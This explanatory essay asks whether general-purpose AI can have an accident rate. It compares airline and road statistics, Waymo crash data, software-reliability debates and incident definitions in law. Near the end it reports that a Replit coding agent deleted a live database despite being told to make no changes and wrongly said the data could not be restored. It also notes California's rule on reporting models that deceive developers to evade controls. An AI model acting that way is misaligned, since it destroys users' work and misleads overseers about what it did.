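# Can General-Purpose AI Have an Accident Rate?

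## What an accident rate is and how flying and driving make one possible

An accident rate is the number of harmful events of a defined kind divided by the amount of activity in which they could have occurred. Airlines and road authorities use such rates to track safety from year to year and to compare operators with different amounts of traffic. Researchers and policy writers now want the same sort of figure for artificial intelligence. The hard case is general-purpose AI, which people can put to many uses its maker did not specify. Today it is usually built on a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text). The same assistant writes code, gives health advice and carries out tasks on the web, and its maker replaces it every few months. People disagree about whether anyone can compute an accident rate for such a system and whether the figure would mean anything. Accident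 rates do work for flying and driving, for reasons that are fairly easy to see.

An accident rate is the number of events divided by exposure. The people counting define in advance what counts as an event, such as an injury, a loss or an error. Exposure is the amount of activity in which that event could have occurred, and it needs a unit, such as the flight, the mile or the patient visit.

IATA (2026), a trade association whose member airlines carry about 85% of the world's air traffic, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025, including those of non-members. Dividing accidents by flights gives 1.32 accidents per million flights. American road safety is usually measured in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, reports 36,640 deaths,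 and its quarterly mileage figures add up to about 3,324 billion miles. Dividing deaths by miles gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The two rates are close in value but measure different things, since the flying rate counts accidents per flight, only eight of which killed anybody, and the driving rate counts deaths per distance.

Dividing by the amount of activity matters most when that amount changes. In the second quarter of 2020, early in the pandemic, 9,164 people died on American roads, compared with 9,193 in the same months of 2019. The count barely changed, but the death rate rose by nearly a third, from 1.09 to 1.43, because people drove roughly a quarter fewer miles.

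### What makes the figures usable

Both calculations depend on six conditions: a recognisable event, a countable activity, a bounded domain, a system stable enough to compare, known exposure, and enough exposure. None of these conditions holds perfectly, even for aircraft.

A recognisable event can be defined quite arbitrarily, as long as two clerks with the same file would agree on whether it happened. IATA counts an accident when people had boarded a commercial aircraft intending to fly and somebody then died, or the aircraft suffered major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of its hull reserve value, whichever is lower. NHTSA counts a death only if it follows within 30 days of a crash on a public road. Even under a written rule, the kind of event counted can change over time. IATA has not raised its $1 million threshold since 2005, so inflation has brought increasingly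 mild damage into the count, and flying has improved somewhat more than the published trend suggests.

Flights and miles can be counted because somebody already has reason to log or estimate them. The global accident rate for flights averages over turboprops, which had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, and jets, which had 1.03. A rate can combine quite different kinds of flight as long as there is a defined limit on what it includes. IATA leaves out executive jets, military and test flights, and piston aircraft, which excludes much of the very mixed activity known as general aviation. Engineers of automated vehicles call such a limit the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions, such as particular streets, speeds and weather, under which an automated system is designed to work.

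IATA reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. It can call the difference progress because aircraft and procedures changed slowly, so a flight was much the same kind of thing in both periods.

Known exposure means that someone counted the activity in the same places as the events. This is easy to get wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided driverless-car incidents from a public database by autonomous miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. As the study warns, the incidents came from several jurisdictions but the miles came from only one. The database also includes near-misses that no police force would record.

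An accident rate also needs enough exposure to be stable. Turboprops of airlines based in the Commonwealth of Independent States had no accidents in 2024 and four in 2025. These airlines make so few turboprop flights that four accidents raised the rate from zero to 64.86 per million flights. The increase probably doesn't mean that their aircraft became that much more dangerous in a year.

### A crash rate for driverless cars

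An AI system can meet these conditions. Waymo runs a taxi service without human drivers in five American metropolitan areas and publishes both its crashes and its miles. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. These figures count any crash that hurt someone, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault.

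The 0.67 is about 180 crashes divided by the mileage. For the 3.77, Waymo started from state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. It counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, to match a fleet's own record, which counts each of its vehicles that crashes. This nearly doubles the human figure. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most collisions involve more than one vehicle.

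Waymo then adjusted the human rate in two ways. The first adjustment corrected for unreported crashes. A federal estimate is that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the reported rate was divided by 0.68, which raised it by nearly half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%, which is smaller than the headline figure but supports the same conclusion. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities and that it cannot easily put an error margin on the estimate. The second adjustment gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

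This matching matters because the human benchmark differs so much between cities. It is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Most of the variation in Waymo's advantage therefore comes from the human benchmark.

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles and splits the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

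A company's account of its own safety invites suspicion, so it helps that outsiders have made the same comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised cars from several companies. They kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than raising the human count to allow for unreported crashes. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over 49.96 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for humans. For injury crashes alone the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Part of the injury reduction arises because 31 of the 64 cars were empty and so had no occupants who could be hurt.

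The rate exists because the cars do one job on mapped roads. Even so, two of the six conditions are only partly met. Waymo updates its software and pools the miles from all releases because it says splitting them would leave too little data for each, so the rate of 0.67 describes a series of programs rather than the current one. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a separate rate of fatal crashes. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which is only a rough guide because it includes freeways, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and it is hard to distinguish a difference from so small a number from chance.

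Among autonomous vehicle companies, exposure is known for Waymo and hardly anyone else. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Without the miles, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, nobody can know how common crashes are for the other companies. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, is therefore too generous in calling autonomous vehicles the one AI domain where the problem of the missing denominator largely does not exist, and in crediting mandatory reporting for this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, which covers every company that files reports, "at the cost of saying nothing about rates".

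### The conditions general-purpose AI appears to lack

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI systems have reached billions of people since ChatGPT launched in 2022. General-purpose AI as a whole therefore has plenty of exposure, though a single version of a system or a rare use of it has much less. The other five conditions are all in some doubt.

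A crash happens at a particular place and time and usually leaves visible damage. Bad medical advice from an AI may do its harm weeks later, to someone who never connects the two, or it may do none because the reader ignored it. A provider can count messages or conversations as easily as an airline counts flights, though choosing which to count is a separate problem. But one conversation may be a request for a rhyme and the next an afternoon's work on a company's accounts, a much larger difference than that between a jet and a turboprop.

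The domain has no obvious boundary either. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining an operational design domain for AI systems in general, because the existing ones describe roads and weather and nobody had extended them to anything else. It adds that most audits of algorithms look at a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it operates. Stability is also a problem, because a new model may be released before anyone has finished measuring the old one, and users find new uses for a model even while it stays the same.

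Providers have logs from which to measure exposure, while outsiders mostly have headline user numbers and scattered incident reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that outsiders cannot use this information alone to tell a more harmful system from a more widely deployed one. It proposes estimating exposure and harm separately.

These doubts apply most strongly to an assistant open to the whole public. The same model in a bounded use (one defined job in one setting, such as drafting notes in a clinic) is much more like a taxi on mapped streets.

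### Existence, estimation and comparison

"Can general-purpose AI have an accident rate?" can mean several things, which may have different answers: whether a rate exists, whether anyone can estimate it, or whether it supports comparison or prediction.

A rate exists only if the event and the exposure are defined clearly enough for the fraction to have a value. Deepfakes, which are synthetic images, voices or videos of real people, don't meet this condition. Santoro asks whether to divide their harms by the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which one could do damage. There is no agreed unit, and until someone settles on one, nobody can calculate a rate, however good the records.

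Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned, had a crash rate, because its cars drove a definite number of miles before it took them off the road in late 2023. Teoh and colleagues attribute 41 police-reportable driverless crashes to those cars, but they could not calculate the rate because they had no published mileage to match the crashes. A rule requiring companies to publish their mileage would solve that problem, but a disclosure rule would not solve the problem with deepfakes.

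A rate can also be easy to calculate and still be useless for ranking. For years, companies testing automated cars in California had to report their test miles and their disengagements, which are times when the automation gave up control or a human took over. Anyone could calculate disengagements per mile, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that this rate could not show whose cars were safer, because the companies chose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and a company that tests on harder streets will see more disengagements. In their view, a comparison needs a consistent event, exposure, domain and baseline. California's motor vehicle department never offered the reports as a ranking.

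Prediction also requires that the future resemble the period measured. Teoh and colleagues decline to extend their 68% figure to cities Waymo hasn't entered or to other companies. Their figures for Austin justify this caution. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven only about half a million miles there and had two police-reportable crashes, which put it slightly above the human rate. By June 2026, it had driven 21 million miles in the city, and its rate of injury crashes, a narrower category than police-reportable crashes, was 84% below the human benchmark.

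## Whether software that can be used for anything has a failure rate

Some engineers and philosophers argue that software, or at least software with no fixed purpose, is not the kind of thing that has a failure rate. This objection would apply even if no mileage were missing and the events were well chosen. The argument is mostly about failures, meaning cases where software does not do what it should, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also bears on accidents, because many accidents begin with a failure and the objections to counting failures apply to counting accidents.

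### Design faults and worn parts

If engineers run a thousand identical pumps until they wear out, they can calculate a mean time between failures and predict roughly how many of the next thousand will fail in a year. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and the same mistake produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Engineers call such failures systematic, to distinguish them from the random failures of worn parts.

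Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, applied this distinction to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Other researchers had borrowed methods from hardware safety to assess AI models. Khlaaf replies that those methods assume random failures, so using them to measure the safety of software is "technically infeasible". She also argues that counting failures would not help anyone find the design error behind them. One of her examples is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. It has a definite cause, and only a design change removes it. She thinks machine learning makes the problem worse, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

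Aviation seems to support her view. The numerical limits that regulators set there are for failures of an aircraft's functions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's advice on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, puts the limit for a catastrophic failure condition at about one in a billion flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one derivation of that number. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically. If none of those hundred failures is to happen in ten million hours, each can occur at a rate of no more than about one in a billion flight hours.

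The software inside those systems gets no such number. Manufacturers usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which American and European regulators both accept. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*, a report for the FAA). Level A is the most critical, and level E carries no requirements. Higher levels require more work during development, such as reviews, tests and records that trace each requirement through to the code. Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A in the previous edition, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. In its guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European regulator EASA asks manufacturers to meet every objective for the assigned level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels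 and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

That warning rules out inferring a failure rate from the development level, but leaves open whether the software has a rate that somebody could measure in service. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, cite a tentative estimate from FAA records of between one failure per ten million hours and one per hundred million, for avionics software whose failures had led to mandatory safety orders. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, recommends statistical testing of software, so safety engineers are divided on this question. The FAA relies on disciplined development because, for systems that perform complex functions, it considers exhaustive testing impossible if nobody can determine all the states the system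 might be in, and impractical if there are too many tests to run.

Rushby points out that the limits on failures are numerical while the software objectives are all about correctness, and that it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by any particular factor. One answer he describes is to estimate the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. The chance of a failure on a given occasion is then the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails on that occasion. Nobody could make this argument for a language model, which sometimes makes errors in most of the tasks people use it for. But frequent errors are easy to count, since an afternoon of testing will reveal a failure that happens once in fifty uses, whereas testing will probably never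 reveal one that happens once in a billion hours.

### Randomness in the inputs

Littlewood and Strigini accept that software failures are systematic. A program that fails on one exact combination of input, internal state and timing will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault. But they argue that "systematic" describes only how a fault turns into a failure. People who use or regulate the program care about when failures happen, which is uncertain because nobody knows exactly which inputs the program will receive or which untried inputs would make it fail. Littlewood and Strigini therefore conclude that the mathematics of reliability suits software as well as it suits hardware.

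A pothole is a reasonable comparison for a software fault. It stays where it is and its effect on a wheel isn't random, but drivers still hit it at a rate that depends on how many of them take that road.

The software equivalent of the traffic is the operational profile, a list of the ways people use a system and each one's share of the total use. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, made the idea a standard part of software testing in the early 1990s. The profile of a cash machine might be 70% withdrawals, 25% balance enquiries and 5% deposits. If testers draw their test cases in those proportions, rather than testing each function equally often, the share of tests that fail is an estimate of the share of real transactions that will fail.

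The overall failure rate is then an average of the rates for the separate uses, weighted by how common each use is:

R = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of all use that goes to use i, rᵢ is the failure rate within that use, and the shares add up to one. The formula follows from counting. Suppose people have N conversations with an assistant, nᵢ of them belong to use i, and fᵢ of those go wrong. Then wᵢ is nᵢ/N, rᵢ is fᵢ/nᵢ, and their product is fᵢ/N. Adding up the products gives all the failures divided by all the conversations. For a past period, the formula holds whether the failures came from worn parts, design faults or anything else, provided that the uses do not overlap and a failure means the same kind of event in each of them. Using old values of w and r to predict future failures assumes that those values will still hold.

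The formula also shows that the failure rate depends on more than the code. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an office program varies with how often people use each function and what they enter. Two firms running the same spreadsheet program can both measure its failure rate correctly and get quite different results.

Daniels and Tudor reject this reply. They dispute the assumption, common in reliability models, that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs, as a coin has the same chance of landing heads. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter on every run. The counter can go no higher than 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. They also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and would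 have had great confidence in it the day before it failed. The total number of hours can also mislead. A million copies running for one hour each add up to as many hours as one copy running for a million, but they give no assurance about what happens in the second hour.

These examples show that a clean record can be a poor guide to the next run, but they don't show that the record has no failure frequency. In the formula, 29 February is a use that has a tiny share and always fails, and the clean record came from a period that left it out. The problem with the million short runs also applies to a general assistant, since a great many brief chats provide little evidence about a task on which the same system works for a day. Counting the long tasks as a separate use with its own rate solves this. But somebody has to notice that a use is different before giving it a rate, and Daniels and Tudor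 are right that the dependence nobody has thought of is the one that causes trouble.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what a past record is worth. Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, used in the same way. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets similar conditions for the statistical method itself. Hours of operation count only if the software has stayed exactly the same, and the environment and the distribution of inputs must also match. An assistant will rarely meet these conditions if its maker replaces it every few months and people keep putting it to new uses.

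The objection from systematic failure is weaker for language models than for the software that prompted it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can succeed and fail on the same request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They ran each task several times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report average scores between 30% and 75% for 14 models. A system that fails on some fraction of identical attempts literally has a failure rate, even for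 a single fixed input, though Khlaaf cites this kind of unpredictability as a reason why hardware methods do not suit AI.

Khlaaf's own framework also uses likelihoods, rating each hazard by its severity and probability. In one illustrative example, she rates the likelihood of a language model writing biased text as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. She calls finding such probabilities for AI an open problem and leaves it to others. Her argument about design faults holds only where it concerns diagnosis. A hospital can use a failure rate to learn how often an AI assistant gets a dose wrong, but somebody still has to investigate the cause.

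### Use without a defined envelope

A cash machine's operational profile is a short list because its users choose from a menu, whereas users of a general assistant can type anything into a blank box. Khlaaf argues that general models have no defined operating envelope, and that they have so many applications, each with its own risks, that evaluating their safety has become intractable.

She compares AI to transport, where a car that can safely drive itself on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in city streets or in snow. Calling the car safe therefore means little until someone names the conditions. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle in every domain. She suggests it would be odd to insist on solving that harder problem first for AI. She proposes defining an operating domain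 and assessing the risks of each application separately.

This is a strong argument against claiming before release that a model is safe for every possible use. Such a claim requires a list of hazards, and nobody can list the hazards of uses that haven't been invented. A failure rate for a past period has to cover only the uses that occurred, and whoever computes it doesn't need to name them. If a provider samples conversations at random from its logs, each use appears in roughly its true proportion, and the share of sampled conversations with a failure estimates R directly.

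Aviation also counts some accidents that it cannot forecast. The FAA exempts certain equipment for emergency evacuations from its probability limits, and asks instead for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of each scenario. The agency also considers it infeasible at present to estimate the probability of mistakes by crews and maintenance staff. IATA still publishes an accident rate for the world's airlines. If a crew's mistake badly damages an aircraft, the rate includes that accident whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

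Random sampling mostly picks up common uses. A use that makes up one conversation in a million will probably be missing from a sample of ten thousand, and it may be the use with the worst consequences. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues left safety out when they combined their reliability measures into one score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still look good on average. So a general assistant can have an overall rate for fairly common failures while its rate for rare, severe ones remains largely unknown.

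### Many classes, many frequencies

A philosophical objection applies even to complete records. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) describes a difficulty that arises whenever someone assigns a probability to an event. The event can be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. The group of cases over which a frequency is computed is called its reference class, and nothing in the event itself determines which one is right.

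In IATA's figures for 2025, for example, a turboprop flight by an airline based in the Commonwealth of Independent States had an accident rate of 1.32 per million when counted among all commercial flights, 4.08 among turboprop flights and 64.86 among turboprop flights by airlines from that region. All three rates are correct, and the largest is nearly fifty times the smallest.

A request to an AI system belongs to even more classes. If a parent asks in Spanish how much paracetamol to give a child, the exchange can be counted among all conversations, or among those about health, dosage, children's dosage or in Spanish. The system may have a different error rate in each class. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but narrower classes contain fewer cases, and somebody has to decide when the statistics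 are no longer reliable.

Hájek argues that this problem, often treated as fatal to the view that probabilities are frequencies, also arises in some form for the main rival accounts, including the one on which a probability is somebody's degree of belief. A company therefore cannot avoid it by replacing accident counts with a panel of experts' estimates of how risky its assistant is, because the experts also have to classify the assistant's use as one kind of thing or another. Since the objection applies to every probability, it is not specific to general-purpose AI, and insurers and airlines have worked with it for a long time.

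Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, are more hopeful about one part of the problem. They argue that when predictions cover many individuals at once, the large numbers help, because statistical tools can then keep the problem small across the whole group. This is encouraging for a provider with millions of conversations, which can check whether splitting health questions by language or by the patient's age affects the errors. It is less useful to the parent, because the tools cannot settle the right probability for any one individual.

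Splitting health questions into ten finer uses changes the separate rates rᵢ but not the overall rate R, because the total numbers of failures and conversations stay the same. For a stated system, population and period, R therefore does not depend on how the analyst sorts the cases, but it does depend on which cases the analyst includes. Free users and business customers together may give a different figure from business customers alone. General-purpose AI lacks the settled conventions that airlines have for what to include, so two honest analysts could publish quite different rates for the same assistant.

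### Safety as a property of a model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, safety questions about a model alone are meaningless because safety depends on the context in which people use it. Their clearest example is phishing. A message that urges someone to open an attachment before a deadline is an ordinary email. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, a model cannot determine whether an essay question is homework.

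If the essay is right, the same output has different chances of doing harm in different places, so the model itself has no single rate of harm. But the essay is mainly about misuse. It says the argument applies to accidents "though less strongly", without giving a full analysis. It also allows that studying models makes sense for one kind of harm, where people rely on wrong legal or medical advice, and cites an investigation that found high rates of incorrect answers to questions about elections in most of the models tested. An accident rate for a general assistant would mostly count cases close to these.

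Both men have since helped to measure such rates in a study with Rabanser and other colleagues. The study measures reliability through an agent's behaviour and leaves out deliberate attacks. It tests 15 models on two fixed sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one that simulates customer service. To assess safety, a language model checks each task for rule violations, such as exposing personal data or carrying out a destructive operation. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations, and the safety score is one minus the risk.

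This is compatible with the earlier essay, because the tasks and rules supply the context that a model on its own lacks. It also means that a model's score for simulated customer service applies only to that model on those tasks. The *New Paper* summary recommends that organisations build their own evaluations for their setting and data.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to the original essay that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He argued that deciding which takes care, and that blanket statements either way do not help. That dispute is about where to intervene, so someone on either side could still count how often an assistant's users came to harm last year.

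### What the rate belongs to

So a general assistant has a failure rate in at least one sense, though it is harder to say whose rate it is. Once somebody defines the event and the unit of exposure, any past period of use has a frequency of failures, even if outsiders cannot calculate it, as with Cruise's crashes.

Cars raise the same question, because how often a car crashes depends on the driver, the roads and the weather as well as the car. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The cars in the two cities are presumably much alike, so most of that gap must come from the streets, the drivers and perhaps the way each city records crashes. People still speak of a crash rate for cars, and they understand it as describing cars, drivers and roads together. To learn about one of the three, they try to hold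 the other two constant, as Waymo tried to do for roads.

For a general assistant, the shares wᵢ depend mostly on the users, who decide what to ask. The rates rᵢ depend partly on the system and partly on the users. A programmer who reads each suggestion before accepting it will catch errors that would do damage in an unattended process. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as a reliability "discount" for tools whose output somebody reviews. Two organisations could therefore give the same model the same tasks and have different accident rates. The safest approach is to attach the rate to a deployment, meaning a particular AI system, including its instructions, tools and safeguards, as used by a particular organisation or public. Comparing several models on identical tasks can show how much of a difference is due to the model, but the level of the scores will still depend on which tasks the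 testers chose.

The comparison with cars is imperfect because all driving is fairly similar. A change in where people drive has a limited effect on the crash rate, but an assistant's failure rate may differ enormously between writing a birthday rhyme and changing a company's database. The more the rates differ between uses, the more the overall rate depends on what people happened to ask for in that period, and the less it reflects the system itself.

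This also limits how far a rate measured in one period applies to the next. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, a number grew too large for the space the program allowed, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Daniels and Tudor use the accident to show what a change in operational profile can do. The fault was already in the software on Ariane 4, but no number of Ariane 4 flights would have revealed it because they never met the conditions that triggered it.

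Even a small change in use can make an old failure rate unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini warn that evidence of failure-free operation in one context usually cannot support a claim about a similar one, because digital systems do not change their behaviour smoothly as mechanical ones tend to. Language models seem to have some of the same problem. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded a task's instructions without changing their meaning, the agents' performance dropped substantially. An old rate is therefore a reasonable forecast only if someone has checked that each use's share and failure rate have stayed roughly the same. With a general assistant, users can change the shares and the maker can change the failure rates without notifying each other.

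## Deciding what counts as an accident

After attaching a rate to a deployment, we still have to decide what the rate should count. Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much paracetamol to give a child, and the answer is too high. The parent may ignore it or measure out that dose. A grandparent may read the packet and catch the mistake in time. If nobody catches it, the child may be sick for a day or suffer lasting liver damage. Someone counting accidents could start at any of five levels: a wrong output, an output that someone relied on, a near miss (an event that could have done harm but did not), a harm, and a serious harm.

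### From wrong output to serious harm

Each step down the ladder matters more to the family and is generally harder for the provider to see. Wrong outputs are the easiest to count, because the provider has the text and can pay doctors, or use another model, to grade a sample. But a wrong dose can hurt the child only if someone gives it. Whether the parent relied on the answer depends on what they did after the conversation ended. A near miss comes to light only if someone notices the mistake and reports it even though no harm was done. If the child goes to hospital, the doctors will record an overdose, but they may well never hear about the assistant.

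Serious harm is a partial exception. Deaths are easier to find than upset stomachs because nearly all of them are officially recorded, but it is hard to find out whether an assistant had any part in one.

Physical accidents tend to have more witnesses than conversations with an AI assistant, which usually only the user and the provider can see. The provider also cannot see what the user did next. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Many road crashes that cause injuries still go unreported.

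For harms that begin with a wrong answer, the steps multiply:

h = e × u × d

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, u is the share of wrong answers that someone acts on, d is the share of those actions that do harm, and h is the number of harms per answer. As an invented example, suppose a model gives parents a million answers about children's doses. If 1% are wrong, parents act on 10% of the wrong ones, and 5% of those actions do harm, there are 10,000 wrong answers, 1,000 cases of reliance and 50 harmed children. If a better model halves the errors, but parents trust it more and act on 30% of the wrong answers, there are 5,000 wrong answers, 1,500 cases of reliance and 75 harmed children, so the harm rate rises by half even though the model makes fewer errors.

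### Definitions in use

The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual harm from potential harm. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm, financial loss and harm from deliberate misuse all count. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to someone's health, or comparably grave harm of the other kinds.

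This works well for sorting reports but less well for counting incidents. If a chatbot gives 400 customers the same wrong policy, the phrase "series of events" allows a clerk to record one incident or 400. Waymo faced a smaller version of this problem when it had to choose whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles.

Wei and Heim's working definition of an incident includes near misses as well as events that did harm. They therefore count the dose that the grandparent catches as an incident, while the OECD counts it as a hazard. They do not present their definition as ideal or ready for practical use, and they found no consensus on how to define an incident as of July 2025.

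The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category, the serious incident. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of European law protecting fundamental rights, and doesn't require those breaches to be serious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are undefined or vague.

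The EU AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report to the EU's AI Office. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, must report to national authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission issued a reporting template for those with systemic risk that November.

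Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union published an amending law that postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until those dates. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, included incident reporting among the duties that lawmakers planned to delay.

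California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm. They include deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured.

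China's rule is at the other extreme. In a later version of their paper, Wei and Heim describe a 2023 regulation that requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, so the output itself counts as the event. Adding Chinese reports to Californian ones would combine events that differ greatly in kind and severity.

Even within one legal system, the number of reports may differ from the number of events. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that companies may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest.

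### Four hard cases

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. Examples of both, along with a deleted database and a large fraud, show how wide a range of events the word "accident" has to cover.

In November 2022, a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages. The passenger noticed the error himself, after he had spent the money. The chatbot's part in the loss is unusually clear because he had a screenshot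 and the tribunal accepted that he had relied on the answer. Any passenger who got the same answer and gave up when the airline refused would be missing from a count of accidents.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a project that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin soon noticed. The agent's command directly caused the deletion, but Replit's platform had also given the agent access to live data. The company responded by separating development databases from live ones. The harm is harder to classify than the cause. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then recovered it. One person might record a harm because the project lost its data for a while, and another might record a near miss because the loss was temporary.

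Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone after his death, and in August they sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, arguing that the chatbot encouraged him. In its reply, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Official statistics would have included his death anyway, but its connection with a chatbot might not have become known if his parents had not looked.

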